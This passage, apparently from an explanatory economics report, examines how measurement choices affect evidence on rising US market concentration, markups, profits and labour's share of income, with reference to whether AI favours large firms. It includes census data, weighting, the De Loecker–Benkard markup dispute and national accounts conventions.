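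Large firms contributed to the decline in local concentration. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI in that ZIP code fell by 1,500 points. Some local shops closed, but the area still had more competing shops than before, and the difference lasted at least seven years.

Two studies with census data reached the opposite conclusion about local sales. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) calculates the HHI for each six-digit industry in each county, and finds that the average for sales rose from 4,120 in 1992 to 4,460 in 2017. *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* (Smith and Ocampo, 2025) focuses on shops, where local markets matter most. It uses the revenue that every US retail store earned from each type of product between 1992 and 2012, and finds that local concentration rose almost in parallel with national concentration.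 Most of the national increase came from chains moving into new places.

The census data are probably more accurate. Businesses must by law report their sales to the Census Bureau, but they don't have to answer the private survey behind NETS, which often fills gaps by estimating sales from the number of employees. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen also cite evidence that NETS under-represents very large firms, which matter most for measuring concentration. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues defend NETS by showing that its distribution of employment across places closely matches the census. This supports the employment data but doesn't show that the sales data, which are in dispute, are accurate.

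Some reports of falling local concentration are about jobs, and the two sides agree about jobs. In the county figures, the HHI for employment fell from 3,330 to 3,100, mainly because work shifted from manufacturing, where one plant often employs most of a county's workers in its industry, to services, where there are more employers. Within individual industries, local employment became more concentrated. The same shift also limited the rise in the HHI for sales, which would have been about 620 points instead of 340 if each industry had kept its 1992 share of total sales.

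Online shopping complicates any measure of local concentration, since a warehouse may serve customers hundreds of miles away. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen repeated their calculation without online sales, and again with those sales spread across each firm's other locations. Local concentration rose in both cases.

Local figures are irrelevant for most AI sellers, because a company can sell access to the same model in every county, which makes its market at least national. Local figures are useful for AI users such as supermarkets and restaurant chains, whose customers live nearby.

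### Weighted or unweighted averages

Two American think tanks have used the 2022 Economic Census to argue that US industries are not becoming more concentrated. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* gives the average CR4 across all six-digit industries:

| Year | Average CR4 |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 35.0% |
| 2007 | 36.8% |
| 2012 | 35.2% |
| 2017 | 34.8% |
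| 2022 | 34.7% |

*Still Insignificant*, a similar analysis published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in December 2025, matches 889 industries between the 2017 and 2022 censuses. It reports that their average CR4 rose from 34.3% to 34.6%, while the median fell from 32% to 30.6%.

Both organisations have a position on antitrust policy. The American Action Forum criticises the Biden administration's stricter enforcement as a "big is bad" approach. ITIF argues against using concentration figures to justify breaking up companies and sees large American firms as a defence against Chinese competitors. The figures come from public census tables, so anyone can check them, but how the two organisations averaged them matters more.

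Neither mentions weighting its average by sales. ITIF describes using sales weights only to combine industries whose codes had merged. Both averages therefore appear unweighted, so an industry with $1 billion in sales counts as much as one with $500 billion.

The choice can make a large difference. Imagine an economy with ten industries, one of which makes half of all sales. CR4 rises by ten percentage points in that industry and falls by one point in each of the other nine. The plain average hardly moves:

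(10 − 9) ÷ 10 = +0.1 points

Weighted by sales, the average rises by much more:

50% × 10 − 50% × 1 = +4.5 points

The plain average describes the typical industry because it counts every industry equally. Weighting industries by their sales gives a better test of whether leading firms are taking a larger share of the economy's sales, since larger industries then count for more.

Sales-weighted figures from the Economic Census do show a clear rise in concentration up to 2017. In *A note on industry concentration measurement*, a 2023 study for the Federal Reserve, Decker and Williams calculated the change in weighted CR4 between 1997 and 2017 for 15 sectors. In the data published with the note, concentration rose in 13 of them. The increase was 18.9 percentage points in retail, 11.7 in wholesale, 8.8 in information and 1.5 in manufacturing. Concentration fell by 5.4 points in health care and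 by half a point in utilities. They report a broadly similar pattern from 2002 to 2017, except in health care. Over those 15 years, the American Action Forum's average fell by 0.2 points.

A weighted average can rise simply because industries that were already concentrated grow faster than others. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen found that the sales-weighted national HHI in the US rose from about 440 in 1992 to 670 in 2017. About four-fifths of that rise remained when they held each industry's weight at its 1992 level, so shifts between industries explain only a small part of it.

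Changes in the industry codes also affect the comparison. The Census Bureau revises the codes every five years, merging some industries and splitting others, and the American Action Forum did not regroup them to make the years comparable. In 2012, for example, one code for several kinds of electricity generation was split into five, including separate codes for solar and wind. The average CR4 for all industries fell by 0.3 percentage points between 2002 and 2022, but it rose by 2.6 points among industries that had figures for both years. The second comparison is better, although the rise is small for a twenty-year period and industries whose codes survived may not be typical.

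Retail is especially hard to track after 2017 because the industry codes changed. The 2017 census put online and mail-order sellers in one very large industry with a low CR4. The 2022 census groups them with stores that sell the same goods, so a website that sells shoes is counted with shoe shops. ITIF combined the old codes to estimate 2017 figures for each new industry, and it warns that the increases it reports for some retail industries are probably too large.

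ITIF also names one exception relevant to AI, "web search portals and all other information services", where CR4 rose by more than 35 percentage points between 2017 and 2022. Search companies use machine learning heavily, so this looks like the kind of industry the AI claim describes. But part of the jump may come from another change in the codes, because the 2017 classification grouped search portals with online publishers and broadcasters. The figure also doesn't show whether machine learning helped the leaders gain share. ITIF expects chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to have taken some of the leaders' business since 2022.

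A 35-point increase in search alone would raise the plain average across 889 industries by only 0.04 points. Search belongs to the information sector, whose 50 largest firms earned $1.3 trillion of its $2.2 trillion in revenue in 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025). The sector's HHI for the top 50 firms was also the highest of any sector. These figures cover a single year, so they do not show a trend.

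Neither think tank gives a sales-weighted change in concentration for 2017 to 2022. Their results are good evidence that concentration barely changed in the typical industry in those years, but they don't show whether it kept rising in the largest industries.

### US output or sales including imports

Census figures for manufacturing leave out imports, but they include goods that American factories export, even though no American customer buys them.

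Counting imports can change the answer for manufacturing. Amiti and Heise (2025), in *U.S. Market Concentration and Import Competition*, studied confidential census data for 1992 to 2012. Concentration rose among US producers, partly because import competition drove some firms out of business and shifted sales from smaller US firms to larger ones. But US firms as a group were losing market share to foreign firms, as Amiti and Heise explain in Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog. When they included foreign exporters' sales, concentration in the US market was stable.

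The original superstar study still found rising concentration after adding imports, possibly because it treated each group of exporting countries as a single firm. If twenty Chinese manufacturers each win 1% of a market, this method counts them as one competitor with 20%, which could be enough to enter the top four. Growing imports from many small firms can then look like rising concentration.

ITIF made a simpler adjustment for 297 industries, nearly all in manufacturing. It divided the sales of the four largest US producers by the size of the US market, defined as US output plus imports minus exports. The average four-firm share (CR4) fell by two percentage points between 2017 and 2022 with this adjustment, but rose by 0.4 points without it.

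The method subtracts exports from the market but not from the sales of the top four, so their calculated share can exceed 100%. In ITIF's example, an industry produces 100, exports 80 and faces imports of 20, which leaves a market of 40. If the four largest producers sell 50, their share is 125%. The calculation also excludes foreign companies from the top four, even if one leads the market. ITIF's figures are therefore weaker evidence than Amiti and Heise's, although both support the same conclusion about foreign competition.

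Imports cannot explain the whole rise in US concentration. Concentration also increased within retail and wholesale industries, where few customers can buy from abroad. In manufacturing, Kwon and colleagues found the largest increase before the 1970s, when globalisation had only begun to accelerate.

The right figure depends on the claim. A measure of whether American customers have fewer suppliers to choose from has to include imports. The superstar hypothesis is about which US producers gain sales and how much they pay their workers, so domestic output is the natural measure. Even if domestic output is concentrating, the cause could be foreign competition rather than technology.

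### Census or Compustat

The Census Bureau released the concentration tables for 2022 in April 2025. ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so the tables show almost none of the effects of generative AI. If the Bureau keeps to the same timetable, the figures for the next census year, 2027, will appear in 2030. The IRS publishes its tables every year but stopped breaking them down by sector after 2013.

Researchers who want newer figures for individual industries therefore often use Compustat, the database of listed companies. Decker and Williams tested it by comparing concentration calculated from Compustat with concentration in the Economic Censuses of 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sources, and 0 would mean none. For CR4 in six-digit industries, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.14. It was below 0.2 for every measure and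 level of industry detail they tried, and slightly negative for the HHI in 2017.

Compustat also tracks changes in concentration poorly. The correlation between the two sources' changes from 2002 to 2017 was at most 0.2 and usually not statistically significant. An industry that became much more concentrated according to Compustat may not have become more concentrated at all.

The biggest problem is that Compustat contains four or fewer listed firms in about 70% of six-digit industries, so CR4 in those industries is automatically 100%. It would still be 100% if those firms lost half their customers to private competitors. In the census, hardly any industry reaches that level.

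Decker and Williams tried to correct this by dividing the sales of the largest listed firms by official estimates of each industry's total sales. The correlation improved, but only to 0.27 for CR4 in 2017. The calculation still left out leading private firms and may have included foreign sales. Compustat also assigns all of a company's sales to one industry. In many industries, the listed companies' sales add up to more than the official total for the entire industry.

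Errors of this size can change a study's conclusion. Decker and Williams looked at whether prices rose faster in concentrated industries during 2021, measuring concentration by the combined share of the eight largest firms. Using Compustat data, they estimated a coefficient of 1.22, which suggests a strong link. Using census data, they estimated −0.03. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the first might have concluded that concentration was driving inflation.

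Company accounts work better for the economy as a whole, because researchers don't have to divide each firm's sales among industries. Kwon and colleagues found that the 500 largest listed companies and the 500 largest corporations in the tax data had similar shares of total corporate sales. But in 2018 about 60 private companies had larger sales than the 500th-largest listed company in Compustat, and private companies have become more important among the largest firms over time.

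## How to check whether leading firms earn more on each sale

A firm can gain market share while earning less on each sale. Suppose a supermarket chain has sales of $100 million and a profit of $5 million. It cuts its prices, doubles its sales to $200 million and earns $6 million. Its market share has risen, but its profit has fallen from 5% of sales to 3%. A firm that raises its prices can lose customers but earn more on each remaining sale. Evidence that sales are concentrating therefore can't show whether leading firms earn more on each sale, which requires data on prices and costs.

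Economists use two measures: the markup, which ignores fixed costs, and the profit rate (profit as a percentage of sales), which deducts them. Most of the evidence covers listed US firms up to 2016. Those years include the spread of computers, software and early machine learning, but not generative AI.

### Estimating a markup from company accounts

Economists who study a single industry often estimate markups by modelling how customers respond to prices, which takes detailed data on each product. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) covers the whole US economy over six decades, and no such data exist on that scale. It therefore uses the production approach, which requires a firm's sales, its spending on a variable input (one it can adjust within the year), and the input's output elasticity. This is the percentage by which output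 rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input.

Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $1 each and spends $50 on materials and production workers, with an elasticity of 0.85. Using 1% more of these inputs costs 50 cents and yields 0.85 more units, so one more unit costs about 59 cents. Dividing the $1 price by this marginal cost gives a markup of 1.7. In general:

marginal cost = spending on the input ÷ (elasticity × output)

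markup = price ÷ marginal cost = elasticity × sales ÷ spending on the input

The method assumes that firms minimize their costs and cannot influence the price of the input. It makes no assumption about how firms compete or what customers want.

Sales and spending come from company accounts, but researchers have to estimate the elasticity by comparing inputs and output across many firms. De Loecker and colleagues estimated it for each broad sector and year. They used "cost of goods sold" as the variable input, which covers the materials, energy and labour that go directly into a product.

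### Higher markups at the top

The average markup of listed US firms, meaning the ratio of price to marginal cost, fell from 1.34 in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues found that the median markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from firms with high markups gaining a larger share of sales.

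This resembles the superstar pattern, but it does not point to technology companies in particular. De Loecker and colleagues found that most of the increase took place within industries and that no sector had systematically higher markups. They had expected markups to rise much more in some sectors, such as technology, than in others.

The size of the increase depends on how researchers average across firms. If the markup is 0.85 times sales divided by the cost of goods sold, two firms that each have $100 of sales and $50 of these costs both have a markup of 1.7. If $40 of sales moves from one to the other and neither firm's costs change, their markups become 2.38 and 1.02. The average weighted by sales rises to 1.97, but the average weighted by cost stays at 1.7 because total sales and costs have not changed. De Loecker and colleagues weighted by sales, which gives the markup on the average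 dollar customers spend. When they weighted by the cost of goods sold, the increase was about half as large.

### Which costs count as variable

Cost of goods sold leaves out overhead, which companies report as selling, general and administrative expenses. Overhead includes marketing, management, most research and often software. A firm that spends more on software and less on production workers can therefore show a higher markup without earning more profit. The table shows an example in which a firm replaces $10 of labour with $10 of software, with profit measured before the cost of capital.

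| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | 50 | 40 |
| Overhead | 30 | 40 |
| Profit | 20 | 20 |
| Markup, only goods sold variable (elasticity 0.85) | 1.70 | 2.125 |
| Markup, overhead also variable (elasticity 0.95) | 1.19 | 1.19 |

If the software costs the same no matter how many customers the firm serves, and each extra sale now costs the firm less, the markup really has risen. But the firm needs the higher markup to pay for the software, and it still keeps $20 of every $100 in sales. If the software bill grows with sales, as a fee per transaction would, it is a variable cost and the markup of 2.125 is wrong.

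In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, Traina (2018) counted all operating expenses as variable costs. On this measure, the average markup of listed firms outside finance and utilities was about 1.15 in 1950, just under 1.10 in the early 1980s and about 1.15 again in 2016. The difference comes from the growth of overhead, because the cost of goods sold fell from about 88% of operating expenses to 78%.

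To check whether overhead is variable, Traina repeated the estimates over three-year periods, which give firms more time to adjust, and got similar results. Traina also found that overhead changed smoothly from year to year. This second check is weak, because spending on a fixed cost, such as a salaried legal department, can also change smoothly.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that Traina's measure is closer to a profit rate than a markup. The 1.19 in the table is 0.95 divided by one minus the 20% profit rate. When they calculated the same measure, it rose from 1.08 in 1980 to 1.18 in 2016. When they instead treated overhead as a production input that firms cannot adjust quickly, the average markup rose by 30 percentage points rather than 40.

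Classifying overhead as a fixed or variable cost affects the markup more than profit, because overhead reduces profit either way. A study that reports only markups based on the cost of goods sold cannot show that software-heavy firms earn more on each sale.

### Whether accounts can reveal the elasticity

The elasticity should measure how output responds, but company accounts record sales in dollars. A firm with market power usually has to cut its price to sell more, so its dollar sales rise by a smaller percentage than its output.

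In the first example, 1% more input costs 50 cents and raises output by 0.85%. A firm that maximises profit expands until another 50 cents of input adds only 50 cents to sales, or 0.5% of its $100 total. If researchers mistake this 0.5 for the output elasticity, which is 0.85, they calculate a markup of 0.5 × 100 ÷ 50, or 1. They would get 1 for any such firm, whatever its true markup. Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch concluded in 2021 that markups estimated this way contain no useful information about true markups.

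De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*, reply that the usual statistical methods rarely produce exactly this elasticity. They argue that sales data give the wrong average level of markups but can still show trends and differences between firms, provided the firms use similar production technology. In their simulations, where they knew the true markups, the correlation between true and estimated markups was 0.94. For French manufacturers, they had data on prices as well as sales, so they could also estimate markups from quantities. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.63 for levels and 0.80 for changes. The rise of 40 percentage points in US markups is therefore better supported than the level of 61% above marginal cost.

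Software could violate the condition that firms use similar technology. If a retailer's new software makes its shop staff less important to its output, the elasticity of the cost of goods sold falls. In the table, a fall from 0.85 to 0.68 would leave the markup at 1.7 after the change. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2024) asked whether markups rose or technology changed, using elasticities they estimated from census data. They found smaller increases in markups than the original study, according to a critique by Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026). The critique has the same title as the article it examines, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*.

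De Loecker and colleagues had already checked whether technology had changed. Their estimated elasticities barely moved over time, and markups followed a similar path when they fixed the elasticity at 0.85 for every firm and year. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, repeats that elasticities have not risen. These findings answer the suggestion that rising elasticities inflated the markups. But elasticities could still have fallen at the largest and most software-heavy firms while the average for their sector stayed the same. When De Loecker and colleagues included overhead as an input in the original study, the elasticity of the cost of goods sold did fall slightly.

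### The replication dispute

Miller re-ran the original analysis with Benkard and Yurukoglu, who also worked on the study of narrow product markets described in the last section. They found that the code dropped every observation without a figure for capital or overhead, which removed 27% of the observations. The article did not mention this restriction. Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS were among the companies that did not consistently report overhead.

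When Benkard and colleagues restored these observations, the average markup rose slowly until 2008 and then jumped, ending close to the original figure for 2016. Almost all the increase came from finance and insurance. Without that sector, the average rose only from slightly under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 by 2016.

The finance figures are unreliable because Compustat counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually doesn't count the interest the lender pays as part of its cost of goods sold. The mortgage company Fannie Mae had an estimated markup of 267% in 2011 and 2,130% in 2016. When Benkard and colleagues added interest payments to financial firms' costs, the economy-wide average markup rose much less.

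Outside finance, they found that markups at existing firms fell on average, whereas the original result was a rise. Sales still moved towards firms with high markups, and markups in the top tenth still rose, but by about half as much as in the original result. The superstar pattern therefore still holds outside finance, but it is weaker.

In an October 2025 reply, De Loecker and colleagues blame outliers in the pharmaceutical industry, according to the abstract reproduced by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*. They argue that some small drug companies, which report costs but almost no sales, distort the elasticities for a large part of manufacturing. They report that their original results hold with other samples and other ways of handling the outliers.

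In their rejoinder, Benkard and colleagues removed the whole pharmaceutical industry, and their results hardly changed. They argue that the reply removed only firms with unusually low markups and kept those with unusually high ones. According to himaginary, they added in an earlier version of the rejoinder that even without the drug companies in question, markups rose only half as much as in the original article.

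The rejoinder answers the point about drug companies well, but the restored data may have a different problem. A company that does not report overhead separately may include some of it in the cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look too low compared with other firms'. Benkard and colleagues found no systematic fault in these companies' data, and the share of firms reporting overhead has stayed near 80% since 1970. However, the gap in measured markups between firms that report overhead and those that do not has widened over time.

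Census data do not settle the dispute. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup in manufacturing rose from about 1.55 in 1977 to 1.8 in 2012. Benkard and colleagues point out that the census trend is closer to their restored sample than to the original one. For retail and wholesale, the estimates have to rely on payroll alone. The estimated wholesale markup falls from 14 in 1982 to 6 in 2012, which would mean wholesalers charged fourteen times their marginal cost in 1982.

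Defenders of the original study also cite evidence from other methods. De Loecker and colleagues compared their results with estimates based on customer demand in seven industries, including beer, cars and airlines, and found similar patterns. Baker and Scott Morton argue that studies using very different methods, each with its own weaknesses, all find that market power has grown. But *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews long-run studies of individual industries and finds that technology mattered a great deal, while weak antitrust enforcement did not appear to be a cause. So a rise in markups does not by itself show that competition has weakened.

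### Measuring profit directly

The most direct test is to subtract all of a firm's costs from its sales. De Loecker and colleagues subtracted the cost of goods sold, overhead and the cost of capital. They found that average profit at listed firms rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016. Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs, but markups rose by more than enough to cover it. Almost all of the increase in profit came from the most profitable firms, as more firms earned 15% of sales or more.

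These figures support the profit claim better than the markup estimates do, but the missing observations affect them too. The calculation subtracts overhead, so it leaves out firms that don't report it, and those firms tend to have lower markups.

The economist Susanto Basu raised a different objection, that an average markup of 1.61 implies impossibly high profits. If every unit cost the same to make and firms had no fixed costs, a markup of 1.61 would mean a profit of 38% of sales. De Loecker and colleagues replied that firms have fixed costs, and that a few firms with very high markups pull up the average. After adjusting for both, they calculated an implied profit of 5% of sales, reasonably close to the 8% they measured.

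Barkai looked for the same change in the national accounts, using "pure profit", meaning profit after pay and the full cost of capital. According to Akimitsu's summary, Barkai found in 2020 that labour's and capital's shares of income both fell while pure profit rose. If firms had simply replaced workers with machines, capital's share should have risen as labour's fell.

No account records the return investors require, so researchers usually estimate the cost of capital by starting with an interest rate, subtracting inflation, and adding allowances for risk and for wear on equipment. Small changes in these assumptions can greatly change the estimated profit. Suppose the five-firm industry from the first section has $1 billion of capital. If that capital costs 10% a year, the industry's profit is $125 million, or 25% of value added. If it costs 13%, the profit is $95 million, or 19%.

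Karabarbounis and Neiman examined this problem in a 2018 paper on "factorless income", the part of national income left after measured payments to labour and estimated payments to capital. Some of it may be pure profit, and some may be a return on capital that the statistics miss, such as designs or in-house software. The rest may appear only because investors require a higher return than interest rates suggest. Karabarbounis and Neiman doubted that factorless income was mostly profit, because that would mean profits rise whenever interest rates fall and were higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years. They thought the most promising explanation was that the required return had been mismeasured.

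De Loecker and colleagues' profit rate also spikes in the mid-1970s, but the spike disappears when they stop subtracting the cost of capital. The increase since 1980 remains. Profit before the cost of capital rose by about seven or eight percentage points of sales, so falling interest rates cannot explain the increase among the listed firms in their sample. Unmeasured capital could still explain it, especially at firms that spend heavily on research and software.

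### Research spending at technology firms

When a company buys a machine, its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. But accounting rules usually require the company to deduct the whole cost of research in the year it spends the money. Research that benefits the company for years therefore never appears as an asset, which can make a technology company look far more profitable than it is.

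Suppose a software company has sales of $100 million and spends $20 million a year on research and $60 million on other costs, leaving a profit of $20 million. Its only recorded assets are buildings and equipment worth $50 million, so its return on recorded assets is 40%. If each year's research loses a fifth of its original value every year, the company also has research worth 20 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 4, or $60 million. Its return on all $110 million of assets is 18%. If investors require a 10% return, the company's pure profit is $9 million, compared with $15 million if only recorded assets are counted.

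Changes in spending cause a different error. If the company doubles its research to $40 million, its reported profit drops to zero that year. If it then stops research, its reported profit rises to $40 million, even though its sales still depend on earlier work. If it instead spread each year's research cost over the following five years, it would report a profit of $20 million in the year of the increase. Reported profits can therefore be too low while a technology company is expanding and too high after it cuts back.

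Research rose from 5% of overhead at listed firms in 1980 to 20% in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues doubt that earlier, unrecorded spending explains the rise in profits, because they calculate that it would have had to grow from 1% of later sales to 8%. They also found that firms that spent more on research had higher profits, a link they would not expect in a competitive market. But the firms that become large are often the ones whose research succeeded, so their profits include a reward for taking the same risk as firms whose research failed.

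### Recent evidence on which firms earn the profits

O'Trakoun (2026) reports in *Profits Without Peril* that US corporate profits reached 13.9% of gross domestic income in the last quarter of 2025, the highest share since the series began in 1947, and stayed there in the first quarter of 2026. This figure combines all corporations, so it can't show whether a few companies or many earned the increase. It also includes the normal return that shareholders require, which pure profit excludes.

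The San Francisco Fed's *Why Are Overall Profits Outpacing Financing Costs?* (2024) separates listed companies from private ones. Since the 1980s, lower interest rates have reduced listed companies' cost of capital by more than a third, and their profits have fallen too. Profits across the economy rose, so the increase must have gone to private companies. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that private companies' returns are now more than 50% higher than those of listed companies. The San Francisco Fed concludes that private companies gained market power or took more risk. Any return that compensates owners for risk is not pure profit.

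This result is hard to reconcile with the rising profits that De Loecker and colleagues found at listed firms. They divided profit by sales, while the newer study compares returns with the cost of capital, which may explain part of the difference. A company that needs more capital for each dollar of sales can earn more on each sale but less on each dollar invested. The newer study also combines company accounts with economy-wide figures, which may not count foreign earnings in the same way. If the newer study is right, studies of listed companies miss the part of the economy where profits grew most. But private companies range from family firms to multinationals, so a high average return does not show that the largest ones earn more.

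A proper test of whether leading firms earn more on each sale requires dividing each firm's profit by its own sales. A finding that a few firms earn a growing share of all profits, like the long rise that Ma and colleagues documented, would not prove the claim. If a firm doubles its share of sales while every firm's margin stays the same, its share of profits doubles too.

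## How to read the fall in labour's share of income

In the second quarter of 2026, workers' pay and benefits came to 52.8% of the output of US businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, cited the figure on 12 November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. He said the decline began in 2001 and called the past year's drop particularly steep, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

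The 52.8% was already out of date when Barr spoke. A week earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had put the share at 53.0% for the third quarter and described that as the lowest in the series, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). For 53.0% to be the lowest, BLS must have revised the second-quarter figure of 52.8% upwards.

The revisions affect the speed of the recent fall more than the level. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) gives the figures as they stood in October: 55.3% at the start of 2025 and 53.6% a year later, a relative fall of 3.1%. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, updated on 5 November, the relative fall over the same four quarters is 1.4%. The revisions therefore removed more than half of the 2025 drop, which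 matters because a sudden drop that year would be the easiest kind to connect with AI.

Labour's share of income stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century, according to *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by New York Fed economists. The share fell in the early 2000s and again during the financial crisis, steadied in the 2010s, and started falling again after the pandemic.

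### Which income the share refers to

The series covers only nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It excludes government, non-profit organisations, farms and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Many news reports describe it incorrectly. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) and Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) call it a share of national income, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) calls it a share of GDP.

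An imaginary economy with an output of 100 shows how much labour's share depends on how it is defined. Businesses produce 76 and pay workers 40. Government and non-profits produce 14 and pay workers 11. Housing provides the remaining 10 in rent, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and employs nobody. Buildings and equipment lose 17 in value during the year.

| Measure | Pay | Income | Labour share |
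|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses only | 40 | 76 | 53% |
| Whole economy | 51 | 100 | 51% |
| Whole economy after depreciation | 51 | 83 | 61% |

National income is close to the third measure because it excludes depreciation. A headline figure of 53% for labour's share of national income could therefore be wrong by several percentage points.

Broader measures also show a decline. WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026), from a socialist news site, cites a calculation by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that labour received 51% of gross domestic income in the first quarter of 2026. This measure covers the whole economy before depreciation. Marginal Revolution's *The decline in labor's share of national income* (2024) gives a figure slightly above 60% for 2022, the lowest since 1929, and notes that the number depends on the measure. Comparing that 60%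 with the 53% for 2026 would wrongly suggest a seven-point fall in four years, because the two figures use different measures.

### Income of people who work for themselves

A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools. BLS cannot observe the split, so it assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, and it treats the rest of their income as a return on capital.

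Suppose a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours a year and employees in the sector cost $40 an hour. BLS counts $80,000 of the plumber's earnings as labour income. If the plumber earns $100,000, it counts the other $20,000 as capital income. If a growing reputation raises the plumber's earnings to $160,000 for the same hours, capital income quadruples to $80,000, even though the plumber still owns the same van.

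Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that this method produced about a third of the fall in the published series over the previous 25 years. The BLS still uses the method.

Owners of companies create a similar problem. In an S corporation, a common legal form for American medical practices and family firms, owners report the profits on their personal tax returns. An owner who works in the business can take income as salary or as profit, and profit avoids payroll tax. The accounts count the salary as labour income and the profit as capital income, even if both depend on the owner's work. BLS's assumption about hourly pay does not correct this, because it covers only owners of unincorporated businesses.

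Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick used tax records to find out how much of this profit is really pay. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) found that a firm's profits typically fell by about three-quarters after its owner retired or died early, so most of the profit had depended on the owner's skills and contacts. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022) estimated that the growth of such firms, and the relabelling of pay as profit within them, explained about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share since 1978.

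### Pay in shares

Many technology companies pay their staff partly in shares. Official statistics usually count this pay as wages when the worker receives the shares or exercises an option to buy them, but they miss some of it because the tax system treats gains on certain options as capital gains. The statistics can also record the pay years after the worker earned it. If a worker earns an option in one year and exercises it five years later, after the share price has risen, all the income appears in the later year.

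Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2023), in *Human Capitalists*, estimated the value of the shares that companies set aside for employees. Counting these shares as pay reduced the fall in labour's share of income since the 1980s by roughly 60%. Most of this pay went to highly skilled workers, so the adjustment adds little to the typical employee's measured pay. Engineers at firms that sell AI can receive much of their pay in shares, so a study that leaves it out will make these firms look more like superstars with low labour shares than they are.

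### Depreciation and housing

BLS divides pay by output before depreciation. Part of that output only replaces worn-out equipment, so neither workers nor owners can spend it. Suppose a firm's value added stays at 100 while pay falls from 60 to 57 and depreciation rises from 10 to 15. Labour's share falls from 60% to 57% before depreciation, but after depreciation it rises slightly, from 66.7% (60 divided by 90) to 67.1% (57 divided by 85). The gap between the two measures grows when firms switch from buildings to computers and software, which they replace much sooner.

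*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) measures capital's share of income after depreciation in the seven largest rich economies. That share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, and its long-run increase since the late 1940s came entirely from housing. Higher housing rents raise capital's share of a country's income without any firm gaining market power, so a test of the superstar hypothesis should exclude them.

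Housing distorts international comparisons even when researchers use only company figures. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, point out that US statistics leave most housing and all the self-employed out of the corporate sector, whereas other countries include large amounts of both. Gutiérrez and Piton put the countries on the same basis and found that labour's share was stable in every major economy except the United States, where it fell. This weakens explanations that should apply equally to all rich countries, such as cheaper computers. It also conflicts with the international evidence for the superstar hypothesis, which relies on labour's share having fallen in Europe too.

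Neither housing result explains away the BLS figure, which already excludes owner-occupied homes.

### Software and research counted as investment

A firm sells goods for 100, buys nothing from other firms and pays 60 in wages. Of that 60, it pays 20 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as an ordinary running cost, value added is 100 and labour's share is 60%. If they treat it as investment, the firm has produced two things, goods worth 100 and software worth 20. Value added rises to 120, and labour's share falls:

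60 ÷ 120 = 50%

Nobody's pay has changed. The extra 20 counts as income for the firm's owners, who now have an asset worth that much.

US statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and added research and development in 2013, revising earlier years each time. These changes lower labour's share in every year, but they create a downward trend only if this kind of investment grows. For example, suppose a firm pays total wages of 60 and has value added of 100 before its programmers' work is counted as investment. If 5 of those wages go to programmers, counting their work raises value added to 105, and labour's share is 57%. If programmers' pay rises to 20 while total wages stay the same, value added becomes 120 and labour's share falls seven points to 50%.

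Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, applied this reasoning to about ninety years of US data. When they treated software, research and artistic originals as running costs, as the accounts used to, labour's share had no downward trend. They concluded that the accounting change explains the entire decline.

The accounting change is justified because software that lasts for years is an asset, and it belongs to the firm rather than the programmers. But much of the extra income only replaces old software. If the firm's existing software loses 20 in value in the year that its programmers write new code worth 20, value added after depreciation is back to 100 and labour's share is 60%. The accounting change lowers labour's share much less when income is measured after depreciation, and it has no effect on the share for a firm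 that is only maintaining its software.

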